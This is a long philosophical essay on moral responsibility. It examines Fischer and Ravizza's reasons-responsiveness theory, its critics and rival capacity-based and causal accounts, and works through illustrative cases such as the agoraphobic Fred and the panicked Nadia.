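Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two driving cases to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. In the first, a driver turns right in the ordinary way. He has guidance control because he steers the car where he wants it to go, and regulative control because he also has the power to steer it somewhere else. In the second, the steering has a fault the driver doesn't know about. If he tried to turn left, the car would veer right, exactly as it does now. But he turns the wheel to the right, the steering works normally, and the car follows. He has no regulative control over where the car goes, but he guides it just as the first driver does. If a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel, he would have had neither kind of control.

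Jones₄, whom Black watches, is in much the same position as the driver of the faulty car. Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires, although the person must also know enough about what they are doing. If they are right, people could be responsible for what they do even if determinism meant that no one could do otherwise. Fischer calls this view semicompatibilism.

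A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the way an action comes about, and Jones₄'s was ordinary deliberation. If Black had intervened by stimulating Jones₄'s brain, the same action would have come about through a different mechanism. So to judge Jones₄, we ask how his deliberation would have responded to other reasons, and we ignore what Black would have done. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms are the same, and they rely on clear cases like this one.

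### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

There are three candidate standards for how well the mechanism must respond to reasons. All three concern possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to do something other than what they actually did.

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, were there sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise that reason and act on it.
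- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- It is moderately responsive if the person would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

Strong responsiveness is too demanding a condition for responsibility. To test for it, we suppose that the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, keep everything else as close to the actual situation as possible, and ask whether they would do otherwise. But people who knowingly do wrong usually have such a reason already and ignore it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* points out, they would all fail the test just because they had done wrong. The dieter would fail too, and nobody would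 be responsible for giving in to temptation.

Weak responsiveness is too lax. Fischer earlier offered it only as a first approximation, and Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, argued that it needed some limit on which reasons count. The encyclopedia gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and enjoying it immensely. She needs money and would stop for exactly $1,000, but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She is weakly responsive, because in one situation she would stop for a good reason, but she hardly seems sane. Responding to several reasons doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to understand than responding to one. McKenna describes Edwina, who helps Edward and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic.

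Moderate responsiveness deals with such cases by separating receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the ability to turn that recognition into choice and action. The theory requires much more receptivity than reactivity. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, adapt an example from the book about a man who thinks that $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket. If he saw nothing wrong with paying $1,001 or $5,000, we would conclude that he hadn't understood what was wrong with paying $1,000. Someone may recognise a reason once by accident, but a pattern of recognition is evidence that they understand it. Fischer and Ravizza ask us to imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer who knows the person's values and beliefs. The interviewer doesn't have to share those values, but the pattern must make sense given them, and the person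 must be in touch with reality.

Reactivity has to meet a lower standard because people often fail to act on reasons they recognise. Matilda might hear that her mother has been badly hurt, say that she ought to go, and carry on dancing. This is ordinary selfishness, but she would be excused if responsibility required people to act reliably on their reasons.

### Ten reasons to leave the cake

The dieter's second slice of cake shows how the three definitions work. Suppose she acts through ordinary deliberation. The table lists the actual situation, then nine others ordered roughly from most to least similar to it. Her promise to her family holds in all ten, and each of the nine adds another reason, which we can assume is good enough by itself.

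| Situation | Does she recognise the reason? | Does she leave the cake because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| She has promised her family to change how she eats (the actual situation) | Yes | No |
| It is the last slice and her husband hasn't had any | Yes | No |
| Her daughter is watching and will be upset | Yes | Yes |
| The eggs came from hens kept in terrible conditions | No | No |
| Her doctor rang that morning with bad test results | Yes | No |
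| A friend offers her $20 to leave it | Yes | No |
| A friend offers her $200 | Yes | Yes |
| A friend offers her $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The cake contains nuts, to which she is severely allergic | Yes | Yes |
| The kitchen is on fire | Yes | Yes |

She is weakly responsive, because weak responsiveness requires only one "yes" in the last column. She is not strongly responsive, because she has a sufficient reason in the actual situation and doesn't act on it.

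Whether she is moderately responsive also depends on the middle column. She recognises nine of the ten reasons, including moral ones such as her promise and her daughter's feelings. She sees no reason in the suffering of the hens, but an interviewer would find this easy to understand after learning that she never thinks about animals when she shops or cooks. It would be much harder to understand if she saw a reason in $20 and in $2,000 but none in $200. Her receptivity therefore forms a pattern, and the "yes" entries in the last column show that she is reactive. If the mechanism is also her own, she is responsible for eating the cake.

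The last column doesn't have to form a pattern. She would give up the cake for $200 but not to protect her heart, which is foolish but not insane.

### Fred and the fire

The dieter would still have been moderately responsive if the only "yes" in the last column had been the one for the fire. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected to the theory with a case like this. Fred is so severely agoraphobic that he hasn't left his house for ten years, despite all his family's efforts and incentives, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires even more than going out, so if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and attended the wedding. Fred recognises reasons in the usual way and would act on at least one of them. The theory therefore implies that he is responsible for staying at home. Mele thinks this is wrong, assuming that Fred isn't to blame for his phobia.

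Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. When a person with such a mechanism fails to act on a particular reason, the mechanism still had the power to respond to it. On this view, Fred's reaction to a fire shows that his deliberation could have responded even to the wedding, although he would have found this extremely hard.

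Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but say that they would not be inclined to blame him. They call him responsible to distinguish him from people whose urges are literally irresistible, or whose brains someone else is controlling, and who are therefore not responsible. In their sense, being responsible only makes someone eligible for praise, blame and similar responses. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer calls responsibility the "gateway" to praiseworthiness and blameworthiness, which also depend on such things as how the person acquired their values and how hard it was to resist a desire. He suggests that a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse may be responsible for acting wrongly but not blameworthy.

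Derk Pereboom, a critic of compatibilism, replied that in the sense at issue in these debates, being responsible for an act means that one would deserve blame if one understood that it was wrong. If he is right, Fischer cannot hold Fred responsible and still excuse him from blame. The dispute is only partly about the word "responsible". If Fred is responsible merely because he would flee a fire, hardly anyone with a phobia or an addiction will fail the test, since we can usually imagine something that would stop them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be excused only if no reason could have moved him. Almost all excuses would then have to come from a separate account of blameworthiness, which Fischer and Ravizza do not provide.

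The claim that reactivity is all of a piece also helps Fischer and Ravizza deal with determinism. If determinism is true, a person who ignored a reason would ignore it again whenever the past and the laws of nature were the same. To find a situation in which the dieter leaves the cake, we have to change something, and in the table we changed her reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna and Paul Russell have noticed an irony here. We blame the dieter for ignoring her promise, but our evidence that she could respond to reasons comes from how she would respond to other things, such as money. Fischer replies that her mechanism had a general power to respond to the very reason she ignored, even if she could not have used it in exactly those circumstances. But he assumes that a reaction to one reason is evidence of a power to react to the rest.

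Fischer and Ravizza's own example of Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasurable drug called Plezu, makes this hard to believe. Suppose Brown would refuse the drug only if he had an especially strong reason, which would give him much more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be operating, so his refusal would not show that his usual mechanism can react. McKenna objects that we could just as well say Brown has one mechanism, which responds only to strong reasons. The example also creates a problem for what Fischer and Ravizza say about Fred, since a fire in the house would presumably give him more energy and focus too. If this changes the mechanism, the fire doesn't show that Fred could have gone to the wedding, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why Brown's case is different.

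Another difficulty is that moderate responsiveness excludes perverse patterns of recognition but not of reaction. Matilda might recognize any sum above $1,000 as a good reason to stop waltzing, as anyone who needed the money would, but stop only for exactly $1,000, and she would still satisfy the definition. Fischer and Ravizza could say that her one reaction reveals a general power, but it looks more like a quirk. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also challenges the idea of a general power, arguing that psychopathy gives us reason to think that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two subsystems.

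McKenna proposes that a responsible person must react to sufficient reasons in more than one situation, though not in as many as those in which they recognise them. Mele pointed out to him that it would be difficult to say how many more than one, and McKenna suggests making the requirement strong enough to exclude the troublesome cases. This is a sensible repair, but our judgements about the cases then set the threshold, so we can't use the threshold to settle cases we disagree about.

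Fischer has become less attached to the original claim. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), he says he could accept a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", on which a reaction to something as remote as a raging fire might not be enough. He adds that the rest of the theory would survive. This seems right, since the main idea is that responsibility depends on how the actual mechanism would respond to reasons, which doesn't require a single reaction to be enough. But he doesn't say where the boundary between the spheres would be, and people with phobias and addictions are likely to be close to it.

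### Making a mechanism one's own

Even a perfectly responsive mechanism might not belong to the person who acts from it. Scientists could secretly implant one in somebody's brain, and Fischer and Ravizza think that this person would not be responsible for what it led them to do, at least at first. They therefore require that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them. This has three conditions:

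- The person sees that their choices and actions have effects in the world, and so sees themselves as the source of their behaviour.
- They accept that they are a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how they use this power.
- They hold both of these views on the basis of appropriate evidence.

People don't have to do this every time they act. Children gradually acquire the relevant beliefs as adults teach, praise and scold them, and by the end they have taken responsibility for acting from a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation. This is why Fischer says that people acquire control partly by taking it.

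Fischer and Ravizza illustrate what someone lacks when he doesn't see himself in this way. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken becomes passive about where his boat goes. An addict who knows that his craving is irresistible, and gives in because there is no point in fighting it, is similarly passive about taking the drug. Neither is engaged in what he does the way responsible people are.

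Mele's character Phil is a better test of the theory. He is a philosopher who has concluded that determinism is true and that nobody is responsible for anything. He still deliberates, cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he no longer believes that he is a fair target of resentment. The theory implies that he isn't one, which seems to make responsibility too easy to escape. Andrew Eshleman has objected that people are often guilty precisely because they fail to see themselves as the source of a harm. Fischer and Ravizza first replied that Phil, like the sailor, lacks a kind of engagement in his own behaviour. But unlike the sailor, who really can't steer, Phil only has an opinion about blame. Fischer later said that he was willing to drop the condition about being a fair target and keep the other two.

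This would deal with Phil, but the condition that he wants to keep would still face a similar problem. An addict might be able to resist his craving but have heard so often that nobody can that he now thinks his choices make no difference. He has stopped seeing himself as the source of what he does. The evidence condition requires people who see themselves as agents to have good grounds for it, but it doesn't settle what follows when someone denies being an agent on bad grounds. If the addict's false belief makes the mechanism no longer his, then persuading people that they are helpless would relieve them of responsibility. It seems better to say that the belief makes it harder for him to resist, and to count it among the things that affect how well he can respond to reasons.

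### Tracing an act to an earlier choice

People may be responsible for an act even if they couldn't respond to reasons at all when they did it. Suppose that two men at a party are so drunk that nothing anyone said could stop them from smashing a window. One has been drinking whisky, knowing what it does to him, and the other has been drinking lemonade that somebody spiked. Although they were in the same condition when they broke the window, most people would blame the whisky drinker, because he was responsive to reasons when he decided to drink. Fischer and Ravizza call this tracing, and they apply it to phobias and addictions as well as to drink. Someone who began taking a drug for fun, well aware of the danger, may be responsible for what a craving makes him do years later, while a patient who became dependent on painkillers after an operation may not be.

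Tracing also explains why Bill's friends can be angry about his drunken rant itself as well as his decision to drink so much. Fischer and Ravizza apply a related idea to Betty, who is asleep and fails to mow the lawn by nine o'clock. Her keeping still may be a consequence of something she did earlier, such as setting her alarm for half past nine, even though it isn't itself something she does.

It is less clear that tracing can help with Johnny, who forgot the new time of Camila's bus but never decided to leave himself without a reminder. Coates and Swenson say an earlier choice must lead to the later behaviour "in the right sort of way", and suggest that the person must have been able to foresee the result, though they don't have a full account. Johnny may have had no particular reason to expect he would forget. If he is responsible because he was able to remember at any point that day,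 we don't need to look for an earlier choice.

Fischer and Ravizza also took tracing to support their view that responsibility always depends on a person's history. Bratman objected that tracing shows only that history matters when someone is unresponsive to reasons at the time of the act, not that it matters when someone is responding normally. Fischer and Ravizza concede that tracing cases are not decisive, but think it would be odd for history to matter in one situation and not the other. This may not be very odd, since we don't need to know how a man learned to read if he can follow a recipe, but if he can't, it is natural to ask whether he skipped school.

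### More and less responsible

Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is either responsible for an act or not, and that only praiseworthiness and blameworthiness come in degrees. Coates and Swenson think that responsibility itself comes in degrees, and they use Fischer and Ravizza's notion of reasons-responsiveness to measure it.

Coates and Swenson compare two friends who promise to pick you up from the airport and don't come. Marcia has been suffering from depression and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching a film he had seen many times and didn't feel like leaving. Both knew that they ought to come. Depression can leave this knowledge intact. Coates and Swenson quote the writer Andrew Solomon, who, when he was depressed, lay in bed weeping because it seemed so idiotic that he couldn't get up and shower. We can suppose that both Marcia and Thomas would have gone out for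 a million dollars, or if the building had been on fire. Both therefore meet the minimum standard, yet Thomas seems more to blame.

On this account, Thomas and Marcia differ in how much the actual situation would have to change for each of them to act on a sufficient reason. Philosophers often compare possible situations, or "worlds", by how similar they are overall. Thomas would have come if the film had been a little duller or if he had felt slightly less lazy. Marcia would have stayed on the couch despite any such change, and only something like the fire would have moved her. Coates and Swenson think this is what we mean when we say it was harder for her. The less the situation would have to change for a person's mechanism to react to a sufficient reason, the more responsible the person is. Only differences in what leads up to the action count. If Black had been standing by to keep Thomas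 on the couch, Thomas would have been just as responsible, because Black would not have done anything.

For the dieter in the table, the nearest such situation is the one in which her daughter is watching. That differs only slightly from her actual situation, so she is highly responsible for eating the cake. Another guest might recognise the same nine reasons but have so strong an urge to eat that only the fire would stop her. She would also be moderately responsive, but much less responsible. Fred would be like this second guest, and most people would probably find that easier to accept than the claim that he is responsible without qualification.

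Receptivity also varies, as the middle column shows. Coates and Swenson imagine that a 14-year-old girl and a 37-year-old man have each robbed a shop. A visible security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are equally reactive in that respect. But the girl is less able to appreciate the full range of moral reasons, or to apply them consistently, and is therefore less responsible. Likewise, a guest at the dieter's table who understood money and fire but had only a hazy idea of why promises matter would be less responsible for breaking one. Coates and Swenson accept that a racist's blindness to certain moral reasons can also reduce responsibility, as it might for someone who grew up in the American South before the Civil War. They use tracing to limit this concession. A person who could once see those reasons well, and lost sight of them by repeatedly choosing to think hateful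 thoughts, gets little or no reduction.

The measure of reactivity works less well for people who are determined to do wrong. Tom, who waited all evening to hurt Ruth, might have been so set on it that only a fire would have stopped him. Somebody with a milder grudge might have kept quiet if Ruth had smiled at him. By this measure the milder man is more responsible for what he says, and Tom's responsibility is reduced as much as Marcia's. Coates and Swenson could reply that spiteful people are usually easy to move with reasons they care about, such as money or embarrassment, so the nearest situation in which Tom keeps quiet is closer than it looks. They could also trace his determination to earlier choices. But if he would have paid to say it, and had never chosen to become that sort of man, it would still be strange to blame him less because he meant it so much. If only a fire would stop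 them, the measure treats a person struggling against an urge the same as a person with no wish to stop, though this difference seems to matter a great deal to how much we should blame them.

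## Is it the mechanism or the person that must respond to reasons?

Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to a mechanism and not to the person, which may seem odd, since it is people who struggle against urges or don't bother to. A simpler theory would say that Tom is responsible for his remark if he himself could have recognised a good reason for keeping quiet and kept quiet because of it. Fischer and Ravizza rejected this theory because of examples like Frankfurt's.

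### Zappa and Garcia

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with a musical example. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo of his own free will. He would gladly switch to the electric guitar if Jimi Hendrix came into the studio and asked him to, so he seems to respond to reasons. But Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon, wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate Zappa if he shows any sign of putting it down. Garcia never has to intervene, and Zappa plays as freely as before. Yet if Hendrix asked for the guitar now, Garcia would make Zappa carry on with the banjo. If responsibility requires the person to respond to reasons, Zappa apparently isn't responsible for playing, even though Garcia has had no effect on it.

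Fischer's solution is the same as for Jones₄. Zappa's ordinary deliberation actually led him to play, and it would have responded to Hendrix if Garcia had not been there, so Zappa can be responsible.

A drawback of this view is that Zappa is responsible because something in him responds to reasons, even though he apparently doesn't. In *Agency*, Robert H. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace who defended Strawson) treats the mechanism as a stand-in for the person. Many theories explain what people do as the work of their mental states, and critics object that these theories leave out the person. On Wallace's reading, the requirement that people take responsibility for their mechanisms is meant to answer this objection by explaining why what the mechanism does counts as what the person does. He doubts that any such stand-in can succeed, since we ordinarily think that people themselves make things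 happen.

### One silence, two mechanisms

Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the mechanism the same and changes the reasons. To use it, we need to know what counts as the same mechanism, and critics object that there is no principle for deciding this. The problem arose in the case of Brown and his drug, but it also arises in much more ordinary cases.

Suppose Nadia has promised to defend her colleague Owen at a staff meeting, where he will be wrongly accused of losing some money. When the moment comes, she panics at the sight of forty people. She thinks about her promise, decides she can't face it, and says nothing. No reason would get her to speak while the panic lasted. The table shows what she would do if the situation were different. In every case she knows she ought to defend him.

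| What is different | Does she panic? | Does she defend Owen? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual situation) | Yes | No |
| Owen is close to tears | Yes | No |
| Owen will lose his job, not just get a warning | Yes | No |
| Nadia's own job depends on it too | Yes | No |
| Only three people come to the meeting | No | Yes |
| The chairman asks for comments in writing | No | Yes |

If her mechanism was ordinary deliberation, it operates in all six situations. She defends Owen in two of them, so the mechanism is moderately responsive and she is responsible for her silence. If her mechanism was panicked deliberation, it operates only in the first four. She never defends him in those, so the mechanism isn't reactive at all and she is not responsible. Both descriptions are true of her, so people can agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether she is responsible.

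Fischer and Ravizza can rule out some descriptions of the mechanism. If determinism is true and the description includes every detail of what went through Nadia's mind, the mechanism would produce silence whenever it operated, so nobody would be responsible for anything. A description such as "whatever goes on in her brain" is too broad, because it would also cover Black's intervention in Jones₄'s brain and give us no reason to leave Black out. The right description must fall somewhere between these two, but both descriptions of Nadia do, so this doesn't tell us which of them to use.

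Fischer and Ravizza invite readers to check whether they distinguish mechanisms consistently. One of their examples is Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted a very strong urge to hit her friend. She would resist the urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. They think it tolerably clear that reasoning with implanted inputs differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning, and that Judith hasn't made this mechanism her own. But they say that Fred, who can't leave his house, does act from his own mechanism, because his phobia developed in a more normal way. This may explain why Fred owns his mechanism and Judith doesn't own hers, but it doesn't help with Nadia, since nobody implanted her panic.

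Even if we knew which mechanism had operated, its general responsiveness to reasons might not settle whether the agent is responsible for a particular act. In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) imagine that Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but for some inexplicable reason he is unable to see this about yours. If his pattern of recognition is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't recognise the reason not to. If it isn't, the theory implies that he wouldn't be responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, although he can see that her pain is a reason not to.

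Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible to reply that nobody could really be like Tony. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim but claims not to see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we assume he is being obstinate. But they point out that Tony might be blind to everyone's pain and still recognise every other type of reason. If pain were the only reason against what he was doing, the problem would return. They therefore consider requiring that he be able to recognise the reason he actually has. This seems the best repair, but it makes the general quality of the mechanism less important, because we would mainly want to know whether he could recognise that particular reason on that occasion.

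### The agent as he actually was

In *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013), Michael McKenna argued that a reasons-responsiveness theory does not need to appeal to mechanisms. On his view, the agent must be able to recognise and react to a suitable range of reasons. He agrees with Frankfurt that responsible people need not be able to do otherwise, so he must explain how Jones₄ can be responsive with Black standing by.

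McKenna argues that Black deprives Jones₄ of the chance to act differently but leaves his own ability to respond to reasons intact. A glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile, and we can confirm this by asking what would happen without the foam. Similarly, we can find out how responsive Jones₄ is by asking what he would do, given various reasons, if Black were absent. Fischer also asks what would happen without the intervener, so McKenna's test gives the same verdict on Jones₄, but it doesn't require us to say that Jones₄'s deliberation is responsive to reasons while he isn't.

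Carl Ginet, who supervised Fischer's dissertation, had suggested something similar. He proposed that we take the agent "as he actually was", with all the dispositions he had at the time, and ask whether he would have responded to a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer called the idea subtle and suggestive but doubted that it would avoid the problem. We would still have to distinguish the agent as he was from the agent as he would have been in other situations, and that distinction seems to need a principle too.

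Nadia's case supports his point. She couldn't have spoken if we hold everything about her fixed, including her panic, but she could have if we treat the panic as a passing condition. The agent-based view does make the problem a little easier to understand, because Nadia in a panic and Nadia at her desk are obviously the same woman, whereas it is hard to say whether they have the same mechanism. It is still unclear which of her temporary conditions we should hold fixed when we ask what she could do. People already argue about this when they ask whether someone was in a fit state to decide.

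Another way to close the gap between person and mechanism is to say that they are the same thing. *Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012) defends this view, on which each person is one reasons-responsive mechanism. The view fits the fact that people are the ones who deliberate. But Jones₄ would have been the same person, and so the same mechanism, if Black had intervened. Anyone who accepts the view therefore can't set Black aside by saying that his intervention would have brought a different mechanism into play. They would need something like McKenna's explanation instead.

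### Capacities

Other philosophers say that responsibility depends on a person's capacities. David Brink and Dana Nelkin developed an influential version of this view in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). They think it is fair to blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This opportunity depends partly on the situation, since a competent person may still have an excuse if a gunman was threatening them. It also depends on two capacities of the person. The cognitive capacity is the ability to recognise moral reasons and judge what they support. The volitional capacity is the ability to act on that judgement despite things like fear, appetite and low spirits.

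Nadia and Tony show why it is useful to separate the capacity to recognize reasons from the capacity to act on them. Nadia knew exactly what she owed Owen, but her panic impaired her ability to do it. Tony could easily have kept his hands to himself if he had seen any reason to. Serious impairment of either capacity can reduce blame, even when the other is intact.

The distinction resembles the one between receptivity and reactivity, but Brink and Nelkin set the same moderate standard for both capacities. On Koepke's (2022) formulation in *Responsibility and Addiction*, a person must regularly be able to recognise sufficient reasons and to act on them. Fred doesn't meet this standard, because he would leave his house for a fire and almost nothing else. Someone who occasionally gives in to temptation still meets it, because people can have an ability without using it every time.

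Koepke also argues that mechanism theories consider too few of a person's abilities. Someone with an addiction may have almost no power to resist an intense craving, but they may have been quite able to stay away from the party where they knew there would be drugs, or to take a medicine that weakens cravings. A theory that examines only the process behind the final act ignores these earlier abilities. Similarly, Nadia knew that crowds frightened her and could have given the chairman a written statement that morning. Owen might reasonably be angrier that she didn't do this than that she stayed silent.

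Fischer and Ravizza could trace her silence to the earlier omission, so the two theories may imply the same verdict about her. On Koepke's view, though, her ability to plan around the fear was already part of her control over whether she kept her promise. Not every such ability can count, because almost everyone could have avoided almost any wrong by acting differently years before. Koepke counts only fairly proximate abilities, which is sensible but leaves much to judgement.

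The case of Jones₄ is a problem for anyone who thinks moral responsibility requires an opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, since Black would have stopped him from taking it. Nelkin replies that people have the relevant ability if they have the necessary skills and nothing is actually interfering with them. Black would interfere if Jones₄ wavered, but Black isn't interfering now.

A harder question is how to tell when somebody has a capacity but isn't using it. Koepke mentions Nicole Vincent's proposal to look at how the person has behaved in similar situations over time. This would often help. If Nadia has spoken at a dozen meetings despite her nerves, her friends will doubt that she was unable to speak at this one. But a man who has never apologised may be able to and simply not want to. A good record can also mislead if, as Chandra Sripada argues, someone who can resist each craving may still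 be almost certain to give in eventually.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit approach the question differently in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015). When we tell a wrongdoer that he could have done better, we seem to mean that he could have done better in that very situation. Evidence that he usually responds to reasons doesn't obviously show this. McGeer and Pettit argue that "you could have done better" is partly a report, but that it also continues the encouragement people give one another beforehand, and that people are more sensitive to reasons when they know that others expect it of them and will hold them to account.

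*The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* (2024) develops this idea by contrasting human capacities with the dispositions of objects. Sugar stays soluble without practice, but the capacity to respond to moral reasons needs feedback from other people to grow and survive. That feedback takes the form of resentment, gratitude and the rest of Strawson's reactive attitudes. If this is right, we can't fully explain the capacity by examining only the person, let alone a mechanism inside them.

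People plausibly learn to respond to reasons in this way, which helps to explain why a child who is only ever treated with contempt may grow up less able to do so. But it is less clear that the usefulness of blame shows that somebody deserved it. Parents often treat small children as slightly more responsible than they are, and the children become more responsible as a result. That may be a good way to raise children, but it doesn't mean that the children could have done better at the time. Blame may also be fitting when it can't improve anyone, as when a man dies an hour after betraying his friends.

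### Frank and Insensitive Frank

McKenna, Fischer and Ravizza, and many capacity theorists explain responsiveness by describing what would happen in other situations. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio asks why those situations should matter. Many philosophers concluded from Jones₄ that responsibility depends on what actually led to an action, and Sartorio argues that responsiveness, as usually understood, is not part of what actually led to it.

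Sartorio's example, as Hu (2022) describes it in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, involves two men. Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would not have done so had he learned that Furt had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy of his own for the same kind of reason, but the news about the children would not have stopped him. Neither enemy has any children. A reasons-responsiveness theorist will say that only Frank acts freely. Yet the same sort of desire seems to have moved both men. Sartorio's slogan is "no difference in freedom without a difference in the causal sequence", so if the men differ only in what they would have done, it seems they shouldn't differ in freedom.

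Sartorio agrees that Frank and Insensitive Frank differ in freedom, and looks for the difference among the actual causes of their actions, which she thinks include absences. Frank shot Furt partly because no children depended on him, but this absence did not help cause Insensitive Frank's action. Likewise, Zappa goes on playing the banjo partly because Hendrix hasn't asked him to stop. On Sartorio's account, a person acts freely when a suitable combination of reasons and absences of reasons causes the action, so she doesn't need to identify a mechanism.

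One drawback is that there are a great many absences. Hu points out that if I stay at home because there is nothing good at the cinema, I also stay at home because no intruder is driving me out, and it is hard to find a principle that counts only the first absence. It is also hard to explain why an absence caused Frank's action without mentioning what he would have done if there had been children. Sartorio allows that facts about other possible situations may underlie facts about causes. But Fischer and Ravizza could say much the same about responsiveness, which they regard as a real feature of the actual process. Hu worries that the dispute may become merely verbal.

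Hu therefore restates the objection in terms of explanation. If a glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility doesn't seem to help explain why it stayed whole. Frank's unused ability to hold his fire doesn't seem to help explain why he fired, either. Frankfurt argued that we should ignore Black because Black doesn't help explain what Jones₄ did, and the same argument seems to imply that we should ignore responsiveness.

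Hu's reply uses David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This information need not name a cause. Philosophers who deny that an absence can cause anything may still accept that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them. Frank's responsiveness gives us information about the belief that moved him, namely that Furt should die. Good enough reasons would have changed his belief, but not Insensitive Frank's. If a belief's kind depends partly on how it interacts with the rest of the mind, the two men acted on different kinds of belief, even though they would have expressed them in the same words. Black's presence, by contrast, gives us no information about what was going on in Jones₄'s mind.

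This is a good answer to the charge that responsiveness is irrelevant, but it is less convincing as an account of who should be excused. Hu compares Insensitive Frank to a patient with Capgras delusion, who can't stop believing that an impostor has replaced his friend, and suggests that Insensitive Frank would probably be excused too. But many vengeful people who aren't ill also have beliefs that no argument will change. The reply also attributes responsiveness to particular beliefs and desires, which are even smaller parts of a person than mechanisms are. A man's belief that his neighbour despises him might be unresponsive to reasons even though he can respond to reasons in how he acts, for instance by being civil to her.

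### A dime in a phone booth

Some psychological experiments seem to suggest that people respond to reasons much less than they suppose. Nelkin discussed the threat this poses to responsibility in *Freedom, Responsibility and the Challenge of Situationism* (2005). Situationists hold that small features of a situation often explain behaviour better than a person's character does. Many of these features, such as a pleasant smell or a bit of good luck, are not reasons for doing what people then do.

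A famous example is an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. They watched 41 people use public telephones in shopping malls and left a dime in the coin return for some of them to find. As each person left the booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the other 25. Finding a dime is no reason to help a stranger, and nobody would have mentioned it if asked why they had stopped.

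The result has not replicated reliably. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974 with 50 people and found no effect. Six of the 15 people who found a dime helped, as did 15 of the 35 who didn't. Levin and Isen reported a similar effect in 1975 on whether people would post a letter left in the booth, but James Weyant and Russell Clark failed to reproduce it two years later with a larger sample. These experiments are poor evidence that finding a coin has much influence on whether people help.

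Other findings are harder to dismiss. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson reported that 63 per cent of seminary students with time to spare offered help to a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. The study had only 40 students, but its finding that hurry makes a difference is plausible. However, being late can be a reason for not stopping. Batson and colleagues found in 1978 that hurry mattered mainly when students thought that somebody was relying on them to arrive. Some of the students who walked past may have badly weighed one obligation against another.

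Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't show that people were unable to respond. Someone who ignores a woman's scattered papers might well stop if she cried out in pain. That one reaction would satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's requirement, so the experiments hardly threaten their theory. They are a greater threat to theories that require people to react regularly, such as Brink and Nelkin's. A standard strict enough to excuse Fred is also harder for ordinary people to meet.

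### Capacities that come and go

Manuel Vargas replies in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013) that people don't have a single power of self-control that stays the same in every situation. They have many capacities, each of which depends on the circumstances. A student may be able to notice and act on a stranger's need when he is strolling across campus, but be much less able to when he is late for a lecture. He would be fully responsible for ignoring the stranger in the first case but not in the second. Experiments that show people doing badly in one kind of circumstance would therefore not excuse them in all circumstances.

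This fits the case of Tony, whose ability to recognise pain as a reason does not extend to your pain. It also fits Nadia, who can be responsible for not writing to the chairman even if she isn't responsible for what happened in the meeting. But it brings back the problem about mechanisms in another form. Nadia's circumstance could be described as a staff meeting, a meeting of forty people, or a panic, and she may have the capacity to speak in the first but not in the third.

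Vargas has more to say about this than Fischer and Ravizza do. He thinks the purpose of holding people responsible is to make them better at recognising and acting on moral considerations, and that we should describe capacities in whatever way best serves this purpose. That favours describing them in terms of kinds of circumstance that people can recognise and learn to handle. People can learn that they are inconsiderate when they are late, for example, whereas they can't guard against not finding a dime. This approach is less arbitrary than relying on intuition, but it implies that whether Nadia could have spoken depends partly on what it would be useful for the rest of us to say about her. Owen might reasonably think it depends only on Nadia.

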